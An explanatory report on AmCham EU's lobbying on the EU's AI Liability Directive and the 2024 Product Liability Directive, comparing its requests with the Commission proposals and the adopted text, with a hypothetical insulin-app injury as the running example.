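# AmCham EU's lobbying on the EU's AI Liability Directive and revised Product Liability Directive

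## September 2022: the Commission's two liability proposals

Product liability law determines who pays when a product injures someone or damages their property. The European Union has had common rules on this since 1985. On 28 September 2022, the European Commission proposed replacing them with a directive that would also cover software (the product liability proposal, COM(2022) 495). On the same day it proposed a second directive, on harm involving artificial intelligence (the AI Liability Directive, or AILD, COM(2022) 496). Each member state has to write a directive into its own law. The first proposal became law in 2024, with changes, and the Commission withdrew the second in 2025.

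The American Chamber of Commerce to the European Union (AmCham EU), which represents American companies with business in Europe, lobbied on both proposals. It had a record 169 member companies at the end of 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Members include large US companies, law firms and public affairs consultancies, and AmCham EU limits non-US corporations to 10% of the total. The letterhead of its *Summary Note* (2024) gives its number in the EU Transparency Register, the voluntary public list of lobbyists, as 5265780509-97. As of May 2026 it declared at least €1.5 million a year in EU lobbying costs, according to LobbyControl's *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026), a report by two groups that campaign against corporate influence. Members also lobby separately, and Amazon alone declared €9 million. The Consumer Affairs Committee published most of AmCham EU's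 papers on liability. Razvan Antemir of Amazon chaired the committee in September 2026, according to AmCham EU's *Advancing EU-US consumer protection cooperation* (2026).

### What a victim had to prove under the old rules

Much of the dispute over the two proposals concerns the difference between fault-based and strict (no-fault) liability. Under fault-based liability, the claimant has to prove that someone did wrong, carelessly or on purpose, and that the wrong caused the claimant damage. Under strict liability for products, the maker of a defective product pays for the damage it causes, whether or not the maker was careless. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2022) on the AILD illustrates this with a traffic accident. The victim may have a fault-based claim against the driver and, if the car had a defect, a no-fault claim against its producer. Fault rules are national,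 and in a few member states the court presumes fault once the victim has proved the damage and the causal link.

The EU's original product liability law, Directive 85/374/EEC (the 1985 Directive), imposes strict liability. Claimants had to prove a defect in the product, damage, and a causal link between them, according to De Luca (2023) in *New Product Liability Directive*, a briefing for the European Parliament. A product is defective, roughly, if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect. The Directive covered death, personal injury and damage to property for private use, but property damage counted only above €500. Member states could cap compensation, but at no less than €70 million. A claimant had three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and the producer's identity, and the producer's liability ended ten years after the product went on the market.

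Another example is a woman with diabetes who uses a phone app to work out her insulin doses. The app is standalone software, meaning that she obtained it separately and not as part of a pump or glucose meter. It uses a machine-learning model to set the dose. One evening the app recommends far too much insulin, she injects it, and her blood sugar falls so low that she collapses and injures herself.

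Under the 1985 Directive, her first problem is whether the app is a product. The Directive defined products as "movables", which was often read to mean only tangible things, and De Luca describes the status of software as a long-running controversy. If the same code had been inside an insulin pump, she could have pointed to the pump as the product. If the court decides that the app is not a product, she has to prove under national fault law that the developer was careless.

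Even if the court accepts the app as a product, she still has to prove the defect, and the developer holds the best evidence of it (training data, test results, logs). The 1985 Directive gave her no right to see any of it, so she would depend on whatever her national courts allowed. The developer might also argue that a later update introduced the error, because the Directive excused a producer if the defect probably did not exist when the product went into circulation.

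### The product liability proposal

The Commission's case for a new law began with its 2018 evaluation of the 1985 Directive. The Commission found the Directive effective overall, but its *Proposal for a Directive on liability for defective products* (2022) lists several shortcomings. It was unclear how the old definitions applied to software, or to devices that need software to work. Proof was difficult in complex cases, such as those involving medicines or AI-enabled products. The limits on claims, including the €500 threshold, were too restrictive.

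The evaluation found that difficulties of proof, the second of these problems, accounted for 53% of rejected claims. This is decent evidence that claims tended to fail on proof. It is weaker evidence of injustice, because some claims that fail for lack of proof deserve to fail. The figure also covers products in general, so it cannot show that people harmed by software fared worse than others.

Under the proposal, software would count as a product, whether embedded in a device or standalone, and so would AI systems. The proposal also covered files for 3D printers and similar machines, and digital services that a product needs to function, such as navigation in a self-driving car. It excluded source code, and free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. This removes the first obstacle for the insulin user, because a commercial app is a product and its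 developer is the manufacturer.

The proposed Product Liability Directive also covered more kinds of damage. Medically recognised psychological harm would count as personal injury, and claimants could recover for lost or corrupted data unless the data was used exclusively for professional purposes. The proposal removed the €500 threshold and the optional cap. It kept the ten-year limit for most claims but extended it to fifteen years for injuries that were slow to appear. Manufacturers would also be liable for some defects that arose after sale, including those caused by updates under their control, machine learning, or a failure to address cybersecurity weaknesses.

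The Commission wanted victims always to have a business inside the EU that they could sue. When the manufacturer was outside the EU, the claim could go to the importer or to the manufacturer's authorised representative. If neither of those was in the EU, it could go to a fulfilment service provider, a company that provides at least two of warehousing, packaging, addressing and dispatching for goods it does not own. Amazon fits this description when its warehouses handle other sellers' goods. A distributor, online or offline, would be liable if it failed to identify any of these businesses when the claimant asked. An online platform could be liable on similar terms if it presented a product as its own. Anyone who substantially modified a product outside the original maker's control would count as its manufacturer.

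Two articles dealt with proof. Article 8, on disclosure of evidence, let a court order the manufacturer to hand over relevant documents or data, subject to protection for trade secrets. The claimant first had to present enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, a standard well short of proof. The insulin user might meet that standard with her prescription, the dose history on her phone and her hospital records, and the court could then order the developer to produce its test results.

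Article 9 added rebuttable presumptions, facts that a court treats as proved unless the other side disproves them. Each had its own trigger.

| The court presumes | When | In the insulin case |
|---|---|---|
| A defect | The manufacturer fails to disclose evidence as ordered | The developer withholds its test results |
| A defect | The product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of damage | The app lacks a safeguard that the law requires of medical software |
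| A defect | An obvious malfunction caused the damage | The app recommends 80 units, after recommending 8 on the same readings the day before |
| A causal link | The claimant has established the defect, and the damage is typical of it | Dangerously low blood sugar is the typical result of an insulin overdose |
| A defect, a causal link, or both | Technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and the claimant shows that the product contributed to the damage and that the missing element is likely | Outsiders cannot trace how the model arrived at the dose |

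The presumption in the last row has the most bearing on AI. De Luca gives the example of "black box" systems, whose workings are opaque. In a factsheet on the new rules, the insurer HDI Global expected this presumption to be of particular concern to manufacturers. The claimant would still need evidence that the app played a part in her injury and that a defect was likely, and the developer could dispute both the likelihood and the claim that proof was too difficult.

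The proposal kept the burden of proof on the insulin user instead of reversing it, which would have made the developer disprove the claim from the outset. She always had to prove her injury. She also had to prove the defect and the causal link unless she could trigger a presumption, but she did not have to show that the developer had been careless.

### The AI Liability Directive

The AILD applied only to claims under fault-based regimes, which the European Parliament's summary describes as those for damage that someone causes intentionally or by negligence. It imposed no strict liability. It changed how a claimant could prove a case but did not change the substance of national fault law.

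The AILD was broad in other respects. *Artificial intelligence liability directive* (Madiega, 2023), another briefing for the Parliament, explains that any person or company could sue any other whose fault had influenced an AI system, for any damage that national law recognised. That could include a breach of privacy. The product liability proposal, by contrast, protected private individuals against manufacturers and a defined list of other businesses.

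Article 3 let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems suspected of causing damage. "High-risk" was a category in the AI Act, the EU's safety law for AI, then still a draft. Someone who had not yet sued could seek an order only after asking the company for the evidence and being refused, and had to present facts supporting the plausibility of the claim. Under the text on EU Monitor, if a defendant disobeyed an order, the court would presume that it had breached the duty of care that the missing evidence was meant to prove. The defendant could rebut that presumption.

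Article 4 dealt with causation. In an AI case the chain has two links, since the defendant's fault has to affect what the system does, and what the system does has to injure the claimant. The first link is the hard one to prove, because it runs through the inside of the model. Article 4 told the court to presume it if three conditions held:

1. The claimant had shown, or the court had presumed under Article 3, that the defendant was at fault. The fault had to be a breach of a duty "directly intended to protect against the damage that occurred", a wording that McCormick (2022), in *New EU liability rules on AI*, reproduces.
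2. It was reasonably likely, in the circumstances, that the fault had influenced the system's output, or its failure to produce one.
3. The claimant had shown that this output, or the lack of it, gave rise to the damage.

Suppose the insulin user sues the developer under national fault law. Her app would probably have counted as high-risk, since the draft AI Act put medical devices that need outside assessment in that category. She establishes fault by obtaining the training records and showing that the developer used poor data, in breach of the AI Act. It is reasonably likely that poor data affected the dose, and her hospital records show that the dose injured her, so the court presumes that the poor data produced the wrong dose. The developer can rebut this by proving that it did not, for example because another company's faulty sensor sent the app a false reading. A failure to file a document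 with a regulator would not have helped her, because the Commission did not consider such a lapse likely to influence an AI system's output.

For a high-risk AI system, the presumption did not apply if the defendant proved that the claimant had enough evidence and expertise to prove the link unaided. For any other AI system, it applied only if the court found the link excessively difficult to prove.

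The AILD would have added little to her claim against the developer, since the product liability proposal would have let her claim without proving fault. It would have mattered more against somebody who was not on that proposal's list of liable businesses. If a clinic had set up the app for her and ignored its instructions, she would have had to prove that the clinic was at fault, and the AILD could have helped her connect the clinic's mistake with the dose.

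The European Commission's *AI Liability Directive* (2022) gave two main reasons for legislating. First, AI's opacity and complexity could make it very expensive for victims to identify who was responsible and prove a case, and some would give up. Second, courts might respond by adapting the existing rules case by case, and governments might pass their own AI laws, so businesses trading across borders could face 27 different regimes. The AI strategies of Czechia, Italy, Malta, Poland and Portugal already mentioned plans to clarify liability. In a 2020 survey, 43% of the companies that planned to adopt AI but had not yet done so named liability as an external obstacle, making it the one cited most often. The Commission estimated that common rules would add between €500 million and €1.1 billion to the value of the EU's AI market.

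The European Commission acknowledged in its impact assessment that these predicted problems had not yet arisen in any court case, because most AI systems of the relevant kind were not on the market. For the product liability proposal, it could at least draw on decades of claims under the 1985 Directive.

Limited evidence may partly explain why the AILD was so cautious. In October 2020 the Parliament asked for strict liability for the operators of high-risk AI systems, and in May 2022 it also called for mandatory insurance. The Commission instead chose rebuttable presumptions, calling them "the least interventionist tool", and declined to reverse the burden of proof for fear of hampering innovation. It deferred the question of strict liability and mandatory insurance to a later review.

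## January 2022 to March 2023: AmCham EU's own papers

The Commission held a twelve-week public consultation before drafting its proposals and received 291 responses, including one from AmCham EU dated 10 January 2022. AmCham EU's written answers in *Civil liability* (2022) amount to the view that "no EU action is required at this point".

AmCham EU argued that the 1985 Directive already covered products containing software, including AI, and that complexity and opacity were not unique to AI. It said that it knew of no evidence that the existing rules were inadequate, and that the AI Act would make AI systems safer. It therefore argued that the Commission should wait until the AI Act had been adopted and implemented before considering new liability rules, and could publish guidance if the existing law needed explaining.

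AmCham EU also set out what a new law should contain if its opposition to one failed. The law should "focus narrowly on serious health and safety risks to consumers from physical products". It should exclude immaterial harms, which AmCham EU considered speculative, and dealings between businesses, which can divide liability by contract. It should also harmonise the rules fully, so that no member state could add its own. AmCham EU saw no need for new insurance duties, and it wanted to keep the development risk defence, which excuses a producer when the science of the time could not have revealed the defect. The European Commission went further than AmCham EU had asked on this defence, proposing to end the option the 1985 Directive gave member states to drop it.

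The advice to wait for the AI Act conflates preventing accidents with compensating the people they harm. The Commission had already explained in its questionnaire that safety law reduces accidents without excluding them, and that liability rules deal with those that still happen. Better training data might have prevented the insulin user's overdose, but safety rules do not compensate her for it. The advice makes more sense as a point about the order of legislation. The legal scholar Philipp Hacker (2022), in *The European AI Liability Directives*, described the liability proposals and the AI Act as "inherently intertwined", and the AILD did take its category of high-risk systems from the AI Act, which was still unfinished. But the wait would have been long, because the EU has since delayed some of the AI Act's duties.

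### The evidence for a gap in the old rules

Much of AmCham EU's case depended on the claim that nobody had shown a problem, and parts of that claim were weak. AmCham EU wrote that it knew of no member state considering changes to liability law because of AI, but the Commission found plans to clarify liability in five national AI strategies. Those plans matter because AmCham EU had conceded that incompatible national laws might justify EU action, although the plans were still far from becoming bills.

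AmCham EU also saw no sign that companies were slow to take up AI. In the European Commission's 2020 survey, however, liability ranked among the top three barriers to using AI. The survey supports the Commission less than it appears to, because a company that names liability as an obstacle may want clearer rules or may equally want less liability, and the headline figures do not separate the two.

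Besides its evaluation's finding about rejected claims, the Commission could cite its consultation as evidence that proof was difficult. According to the European Commission, 77% of respondents thought that technically complex products made proof difficult for injured people. Respondents chose to take part, and their answers followed their interests. Among consumer organisations, NGOs and members of the public, 95% agreed, compared with 38% of business respondents. Still, more than a third of business respondents saw a difficulty, while AmCham EU saw "no demonstrated obstacle to compensation".

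The best evidence for AmCham EU's side came from another lobby, BusinessEurope, which represents 40 national industry associations. A footnote in its *Product Liability and AI Liability Directives* (2023) cites the Commission's own 2018 evaluation, with data from 2000 to 2016. According to BusinessEurope, the parties settled 60 to 70% of cases amicably without any trouble over evidence, and such trouble arose mainly with medicines and medical products. The footnote also reports that 40% of all cases failed for lack of evidence. The two figures add up to at least 100%, so they probably describe different sets of cases.

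A high settlement rate is poor evidence that claimants could easily prove their cases. A claimant who expects to lose in court because the manufacturer holds all the documents has good reason to accept a low offer, and that would appear in the statistics as an amicable settlement.

Neither side's figures provide much evidence about software. BusinessEurope noted that the evaluation had found only one claim for lost data, which failed because the claimant could not prove a defect. AmCham EU could fairly say that nobody had documented a series of uncompensated injuries from AI. But one would also expect few software cases under a law that might not cover standalone software.

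### Standalone software

AmCham EU responded to the product liability proposal on 11 December 2022, after the Commission had rejected its advice to do nothing. AmCham EU's *Feedback on Product Liability Directive proposal* (2022) goes through the draft topic by topic. Its largest request is that "strict liability should not be expanded to cover standalone software".

AmCham EU argued that standalone software differs from physical products, which can injure people when defective and cannot be repaired remotely. It said that software always has bugs, but that developers can fix them with updates and that they "cannot physically act upon persons or property". It concluded that strict liability would do little for consumers and might discourage developers from innovating. Other opponents used almost the same words. ITI, a technology industry association, argued that software poses less risk of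 physical harm and, unlike hardware, can be repaired remotely. The think tank ECIPE agreed, and its *Increasing Systemic Legal Risks in the EU* adds that developers often lack control over how other companies integrate their software.

Liability under the Directive depends on whether a defect caused the injury, and a wrong dose on the insulin app's screen can cause one as surely as a faulty pump can, even though the woman injects herself. AmCham EU had similar examples from the start, because the Commission's questionnaire covered the software in blood glucose meters and software that interprets medical scans. The Commission later gave a medical smartphone app as its example of standalone software that may itself cause harm. Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026) reported that Character.AI, an AI companion service, faced lawsuits over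 the deaths of users who were minors. A lawsuit does not establish the cause of a death, but these claims also concern software that cannot physically act on anyone.

The point about updates is no stronger. An update protects later users but doesn't help someone the software has already injured. Remote updates also don't distinguish standalone software from embedded software, which AmCham EU accepted was covered by the 1985 Directive. A manufacturer can often update the software in an insulin pump remotely too. If anything, remote access is a reason for more liability, because the developer can still remove the danger after the sale.

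BusinessEurope had a better argument. It cited *Krone*, an EU Court of Justice ruling about health advice in a newspaper, to support keeping pure information outside the Directive. If a printed table of insulin doses is not a product, it is fair to ask why an app that displays the same table should be one. The European Commission excluded source code as "pure information" but covered software because it can cause damage "through its execution". That distinction works for an app that calculates a dose from a user's readings, but less well for one that only displays text.

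AmCham EU also made a narrower request, for "a clearer link to safety-specific uses/scenarios of software and AI". It objected that the proposal covered AI systems at every level of risk, and warned that producers might hold back AI products that were safer than the alternatives. BusinessEurope suggested limiting strict liability to high-risk AI if AI stayed in the law. Either limit would probably have left the insulin user her claim, so both are easier to defend than a blanket exclusion. They would have saved the makers of harmless programs less than it seems, because software that causes no injury or damage produces few claims.

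AmCham EU had a sound drafting point about open-source software, whose code anyone may use and change. The Commission had exempted non-commercial open-source software only in recital 13, part of the introductory text that explains a directive, while the article defining a product included software without exception. AmCham EU asked for the exclusion to go "directly into the article". Its proposed exclusion, for "open-source software and software code", was also broader than the Commission's because it did not repeat the condition that the software be non-commercial. AmCham EU also complained that "related services", the digital services a product needs to function, could be read to include almost any service that interacts with a product.

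### Data loss, psychological harm and cybersecurity

The proposal's coverage of data loss gave ordinary software companies the most reason to worry. A bug in a photo app will rarely hurt anyone, but it can delete thousands of people's pictures at once. AmCham EU wanted to tie compensation for data loss to the safety of the product and to have the law define when a loss becomes material. Otherwise, it expected "waves of compensation claims". The concern was reasonable because, although the proposal limited compensation to material losses, such as the cost of restoring files, it set no minimum amount and allowed claimants to combine small claims in a collective lawsuit.

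AmCham EU was less persuasive on psychological harm. It objected that "medically recognised" harm had no clear definition and that national courts would interpret it differently. It then discussed the term as though it covered "emotional health, wellbeing and behavioural change", which is much wider than the proposal's wording. BusinessEurope, which shared the concern, quoted the Commission's explanation that a diagnosed condition generally counts as personal injury and that "just stress or anxiety" does not. It remained unclear what evidence a claimant would need.

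AmCham EU also asked that a product should not count as defective because of "issues related to safety-relevant cybersecurity requirements". It thought it unfair to hold a producer liable when an attacker exploits a weakness that nobody knew about. The development risk defence already covers part of that case, but it depends on the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, so a manufacturer cannot rely on its own ignorance. As worded, AmCham EU's request would also have protected a company that knew of a weakness and did not fix it. But the European Commission reported broad agreement among all groups in the consultation that a cybersecurity weakness could make a product defective, and 70% of respondents favoured possible liability for failing to supply security updates.

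### Whether the presumptions reversed the burden of proof

AmCham EU argued that the proposal's presumptions "effectively amount to a reversal of the burden of proof" for technically complex products. It said companies would have to "prove a negative" by showing that their product did not cause the harm, and that some would lack the data to do so. BusinessEurope used stronger language, describing the approach as "guilty until proven innocent".

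The European Commission had considered a true reversal of the burden of proof in its impact assessment and rejected it. Under the presumption for complex cases, the insulin user still has to show, with "sufficiently relevant evidence", that a defect was likely. She can do that easily if the app recommended 80 units the day after recommending 8 on the same readings, but if it recommended 9, she probably cannot, and the presumption does not apply.

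AmCham EU had a stronger case when it called the conditions vague. The proposal left courts to judge "complexity" case by case, with machine learning as one factor, and a claimant had to argue that proof was excessively difficult but did not have to prove it. Most claims about AI might meet that condition. The presumption would then depend mainly on whether a defect was likely, and the proposal did not define "likely" either. In a court that asks only whether something is more probable than not, a claimant who has shown a likely defect has almost proved it already, so the presumption adds little. In Germany, where the judge normally has to be convinced of a fact, the presumption could decide the case. AmCham EU's request to clarify "what the claimant must do and prove" was therefore reasonable, and much more modest than its complaint.

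Some companies lack the necessary data, particularly those that supply one component of a larger system, and this is a real problem. But a developer usually has more say than a patient over what the software records. The proposal also treated a missing log as grounds for presuming that a product was defective if the law required the product to keep that log.

Consumer groups did not think they had won a reversal of the burden of proof. The European consumer organisation BEUC (2022) had asked the Commission to shift the burden in its reply to the consultation. After the proposal came out, the German consumer federation vzbv still listed reversal as the first core recommendation in its *Necessary system update* (2022), which appeared three days before AmCham EU's paper. Hacker also thought the Commission was too cautious, and called the two proposals a "half-hearted approach" in the subtitle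 of his paper.

AmCham EU and the Commission differed little on disclosure. AmCham EU wanted judges to order the release of trade secrets only where the information was "relevant and necessary" to show a defect. It also wanted to limit disclosure to evidence about the defect, the causal link and who was liable. The proposal already limited disclosure to what was "necessary and proportionate" and required courts to weigh the protection of trade secrets. AmCham EU worried mainly that national courts would apply these terms differently, and that courts in many continental legal systems had little experience of such orders. Tighter wording would have helped only partly, since judges in 27 countries would still have had to decide what was necessary.

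### Thresholds and time limits

AmCham EU asked the EU to keep the €500 threshold for property damage and the option to cap compensation at €70 million or more, and to make both figures the same in every member state. It argued that the threshold "prevents frivolous claims" and that a cap makes the risk insurable. It was most concerned about the combined effect of removing these limits and adding new products, kinds of damage and presumptions.

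The European Commission had estimated that the cost would be small. It expected easier proof and looser limits to add between €14.35 million and €28.71 million a year to producers' insurance premiums, and the wider scope, including standalone software, to add between €4.35 million and €8.69 million. These figures may be unreliable, because the matching estimate of extra compensation from easier proof and looser limits ran from €0.20 million to €43.54 million a year, a range so wide that it suggests the amount was largely unknown. But AmCham EU offered no estimate of its own to support its prediction of "excessive claims".

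AmCham EU also misdescribed the time limit, writing that the proposal "extends the longstop period from 10 to 15 years". The longstop period is the time after which a manufacturer is no longer liable. The fifteen years applied only to personal injuries that were slow to appear. The insulin user, who collapsed the same evening, would have had ten years, as would anyone claiming for lost data or damaged property. AmCham EU's objection that fifteen years did not suit "the reality of software development" therefore concerned a small class of cases.

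AmCham EU also asked whether each update to standalone software would restart the period after which the developer's liability expires. Under the proposal, a substantial modification would restart it, and product safety rules would determine what counted as substantial. If every update counted, the developer of an app that changes every few weeks might remain liable indefinitely.

### Warehouses and marketplaces

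AmCham EU's last group of requests concerned companies that handle or sell goods without making them. It argued that online marketplaces and retailers should be liable only if "no other party in the EU can be identified within one month", and that fulfilment service providers should be treated no worse. It asked the Commission to delete Article 7(3), the separate rule for fulfilment providers, and to apply the distributors' rule in Article 7(5) to those providers instead.

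Suppose a phone charger made by a manufacturer in China catches fire. There is no importer or representative in the EU, and the charger was in an Amazon warehouse when the customer ordered it. Under Article 7(3), the customer could claim against Amazon as the fulfilment provider. Article 7(5) made a distributor liable only if it failed, within a month of a request, to identify a liable business or "the person who supplied" it with the product. Under that wording, Amazon might have escaped liability by naming a seller in China, although a recital suggested that the business it named had to be in the EU. The change could have left the customer with no one they could practically sue. BEUC, by contrast, wanted marketplaces to be liable whenever the businesses ahead of them in the supply chain were out of reach.

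In exchange, AmCham EU proposed making authorised representatives "reliable", which was its most constructive idea. It wrote that a rogue manufacturer could at the time easily invent a "phantom" representative with false contact details. It suggested minimum qualifications, accreditation and a public database where consumers, warehouses and regulators could check that a representative existed. This would have helped people like the customer with the burnt charger, if the representative had enough money or insurance to pay. AmCham EU did say that the risk had to be insurable, and used this as a further argument for keeping the cap.

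### March 2023 and the AI Liability Directive

AmCham EU published a further position paper, *Product Liability Directive* (2023), on 13 March 2023. Its summary repeats the opening complaint of December almost word for word, saying that the proposal fails to consider national tort and contract law and "risks introducing strict liability as a standard for all claims". The text of the proposal does not support this, because it applied strict liability only to defective products and listed kinds of damage, and Article 2 expressly preserved claims under national contract and fault law. On the consumer side, BEUC's *Revision of the Product Liability Directive* (2023), published a week earlier, called for the urgent adaptation of the 1985 rules to digital technology.

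The papers of December 2022 and March 2023 both address the product liability proposal. The main source for AmCham EU's view of fault-based claims over AI in this period is its consultation response of January 2022, which opposed any new AI liability rules eight months before the Commission proposed the AILD. BusinessEurope covered both drafts in a single paper in April 2023, which supported a fault-based regime for AI in principle but opposed the AILD's presumptions. In January 2025, AmCham EU and other industry associations issued a statement on the AILD alone, calling for its withdrawal (*Joint statement*, 2025).

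## May 2023 to October 2024: the negotiations and the adopted Directive

The Commission drafts EU laws, but the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, must agree on the final wording. Each adopts its own version, and the three institutions then negotiate a common text in meetings called trilogues. Between May and December 2023, AmCham EU signed five texts on the product liability proposal. In the first, it asked legislators to leave software out of the law. The last was almost entirely about the burden of proof.

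### From software to the burden of proof

AmCham EU and eight other associations addressed the first text, *Negotiations on the Revision of the Directive on Liability for Defective Products* (2023), to members of the Parliament and a Council working party on 24 May. They wanted to exclude "software, AI applications and services" from the Directive, arguing that these cause material harm only as part of a tangible product. That argument supports excluding standalone software, as AmCham EU had requested in December 2022, but not the software inside a car or an insulin pump, which the letter's wording would also have excluded.

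The associations also wanted to leave data loss and psychological harm to other laws, and asked legislators to consider minimum and maximum amounts for claims. They called for safeguards against "fishing expeditions", meaning broad demands for documents made in the hope of finding something useful.

On 4 May, Eugen Jurzyca, one of the members of Parliament working on the proposal, had suggested excluding standalone software, according to Parltrack's *Activities of Eugen JURZYCA related to 2022/0302(COD)*. But on 14 June, three weeks after the letter, the governments agreed on a version that kept software in and specified that online services selling access to software counted too. Parliament's two responsible committees also kept software in when they adopted their version on 9 October, by 33 votes to 2.

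Four days before that vote, AmCham EU had changed its emphasis. Its *Statement on the Product Liability Directive* (2023) supported "many of the changes" and did not mention software. It objected to a possible reversal of the burden of proof, which it called a radical change to a fundamental principle of EU law. It warned that companies might settle claims early just to avoid the cost and risk of a trial. This is plausible, but it is another reason to doubt that BusinessEurope's settlement figures show claims were easy to prove.

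On 26 October, AmCham EU and seven other associations issued *The Revision of the Directive on Liability for Defective Products* (2023). They accepted that software was "set to be part of the definition" of a product but asked for limits. Several of these limits came from wording that Parliament or the Council had already adopted. Parliament had proposed compensating data losses only if they were irreversible and above €1,000, and letting defendants as well as claimants request evidence. The Council had written that the content of digital files, such as e-books, is not a product, and the associations repeated this almost word for word.

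One of the requested limits would have reopened the question of which software the law covered. The associations wanted it to cover software only to the extent that the software was essential to a product that contained it or was connected with it, "as proposed in the Parliament's mandate". But Parliament had written that the *risk of damage* depends on how essential the software is, and had kept all commercial software in scope. The associations' version could have excluded most phone apps, since a phone works without them.

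The fourth text was an article of 27 November by Susan Danger, AmCham EU's chief executive. *Radical changes to Europe's product liability rules* (Danger, 2023) focused on the burden of proof and on who would profit from lawsuits. Its examples were processed food, medical products and pharmaceuticals, so the objection now concerned far more than the technology sector.

### "Possible" or "likely"

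By 18 October, the negotiators had a 113-page table that set the European Commission's wording beside Parliament's and the Council's. All three agreed that claimants needed help when technical or scientific complexity made proof excessively difficult. They disagreed over what a claimant had to show before the court would presume a defect or a causal link.

The European Commission's article required "sufficiently relevant evidence" that the product contributed to the damage, and that it was likely defective or that a defect was a likely cause. The Council rewrote the article but kept "likely". The European Parliament's *Report on the proposal for a directive on liability for defective products* (2023) lowered the test, so that a claimant would need relevant evidence that the product had possibly contributed to the damage, and that it was possibly defective or that a defect was a possible cause.

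This difference was large because a defect is a possible explanation for many accidents. Parliament also deleted the recital which said that claimants had to show likelihood "to avoid a reversal of the burden of proof". AmCham EU therefore had good reason to worry about complex cases. Parliament's lead negotiators, Pascal Arimont and Vlad-Marius Botoş, had preferred a stricter test than the Commission's. They wrote that they wanted to help claimants when a defect was "highly likely".

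Danger claimed that judges would have to assume a defect and a causal link whenever damage was "difficult to explain". Every version did make the presumption mandatory, but only once a claimant had met conditions that she left out. She asked whether a factory-made vegan sausage would count as technically or scientifically complex, since the average person eating it cannot explain its contents. Under every version, the complexity had to make *proof* excessively difficult, and if a sausage gives someone food poisoning, a laboratory may be able to test the rest of the packet.

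The example is more reasonable for a slow illness, because the Commission had itself named the link between a food product and a health condition as potentially complex. Suppose a man develops liver disease after eating the sausages for years and blames a contaminant, but has no old packets to test. The result depends on the version:

- Under the Commission's proposal, he has to show that the sausages contributed to his disease and that contamination was likely.
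- Under the Council's version, he does not have to prove separately that the sausages contributed. If he can prove neither the contamination nor its effect, he has to show that both are likely.
- Under Parliament's version, evidence that contamination was possible and could have caused the disease might be enough. A test that found the contaminant in another batch might meet that standard.

Danger's claim is therefore closest to Parliament's version, but it overstates even that version by saying that courts would presume medical products defective "without any meaningful evidence". The claimant needed relevant evidence, and the manufacturer could defeat the presumption by showing that the claimant had enough evidence to prove the case without the presumption.

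Danger's other main argument was that the law would benefit claimants' lawyers and litigation funders, investors who pay for a lawsuit in return for a share of the proceeds. Making claims easier to prove does make them more attractive to investors, and separate EU rules let organisations sue on behalf of many consumers at once. But she gave no figures for how much compensation funders take or how many unfounded claims she expected. When each victim has lost little, a funded collective claim may be the only practical way to seek compensation.

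The negotiators reached a deal on 14 December. Three days later, AmCham EU welcomed the requirement that claimants show the "likelihood" of a defect. The Council's press release also said that a court "may" decide to apply this test, and AmCham EU hoped this meant member states would have some discretion. The official text, the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), kept "likely", but under Article 10(4) a court "shall presume" the defect, the causal link or both once the claimant has met the conditions. The court still judges whether proof is excessively difficult, and the manufacturer can dispute that it is.

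AmCham EU had also asked for a clearer test, and it partly got one. Recital 48 states that "likely" is a lower standard than the "high degree of probability" that national law often requires, but does not specify how much lower.

Member states' ambassadors confirmed the compromise on the European Commission's proposal on 24 January 2024. Parliament approved it on 12 March by 543 votes to 6, with 58 abstentions (European Parliament, *Liability for defective products*). It was signed on 23 October 2024 as Directive (EU) 2024/2853 (EU Monitor, *Directive 2024/2853*).

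### Requests and results

In the table, "2022" under AmCham EU's requests refers to its paper of December 2022, and the 2023 dates refer to the joint texts.

| Topic | 1985 Directive | 2022 proposal | AmCham EU's request | 2024 Directive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standalone software | Covers "movables"; status of software unclear | A product (Art. 4(1)) | Exclude it (2022, May 2023) | A product (Art. 4(1)), including software supplied online (recital 13) |
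| Open-source software | No specific rule | Exempt if non-commercial, but only in recital 13 | Exempt all of it, in an article (2022) | Exempt if non-commercial (Art. 2(2)) |
| Information and source code | No specific rule | Source code is not a product (recital 12) | Exclude software code (2022) and the content of digital files (Oct 2023) | Neither is a product (recital 13), but files that control 3D printers and similar machines are (Art. 4(1)–(2)) |
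| Psychological harm | Covers personal injury; does not mention psychological harm | Covers "medically recognised" harm (Art. 4(6)) | Define it (2022); leave it to other laws (May 2023); require a doctor's certificate and serious effects (Oct 2023) | Covers "medically recognised" damage (Art. 6(1)(a)); recital 21 adds medical certification |
| Data loss | No specific rule | Covers data unless its use is exclusively professional (Art. 4(6)) | Set a threshold (2022); drop it, or cover only irreversible loss above €1,000 (Oct 2023) | Covers only data with no professional use; no minimum (Art. 6(1)(c)) |
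| Cybersecurity | No specific rule | Safety-relevant requirements count in judging a defect (Art. 6(1)(f)) | Not a ground for finding a defect (2022); a defect only if the product breaches the law (Oct 2023) | Requirements still count (Art. 7(2)(f)); a breach is only one example of a defect (recital 32) |
| Presumptions | None; the claimant proves defect, damage and causal link (Art. 4) | Several; "likely" in complex cases (Art. 9) | Clarify the test (2022); require a "strong possibility" of a defect (Oct 2023) | Several; "likely" in complex cases (Art. 10) |
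| Disclosure by both parties | No rule | Defendant only (Art. 8(1)) | Both parties (Oct 2023) | Both parties (Art. 9(1)–(2)) |
| Trade secrets | No rule | Disclosure must be "necessary and proportionate"; courts can protect secrets during the case (Art. 8(2)–(4)) | Disclosure only if "relevant and necessary" to show a defect (2022) | Same test; protection can continue after the case (Art. 9(3)–(5)) |
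| Threshold and cap | Property damage above €500; optional cap of at least €70 million | Neither | Keep both (2022) | Neither; Art. 15 bars national caps |
| Time limits | 3 years to sue; liability ends after 10 | Same, but 15 years for slow injuries (Art. 14) | No extension; clarify the effect of updates (2022); end liability with the software's expected life (Oct 2023) | 3 years to sue (Art. 16); liability ends after 10, or 25 for slow injuries (Art. 17) |
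| Fulfilment services and marketplaces | Names neither; suppliers liable if they fail to identify the producer or their own supplier (Art. 3(3)) | Fulfilment services liable if the EU has no importer or representative (Art. 7(3)); some marketplaces treated as distributors (Art. 7(6)) | Treat fulfilment services like distributors (2022) | Same structure as the proposal (Art. 8(1), (3) and (4)) |

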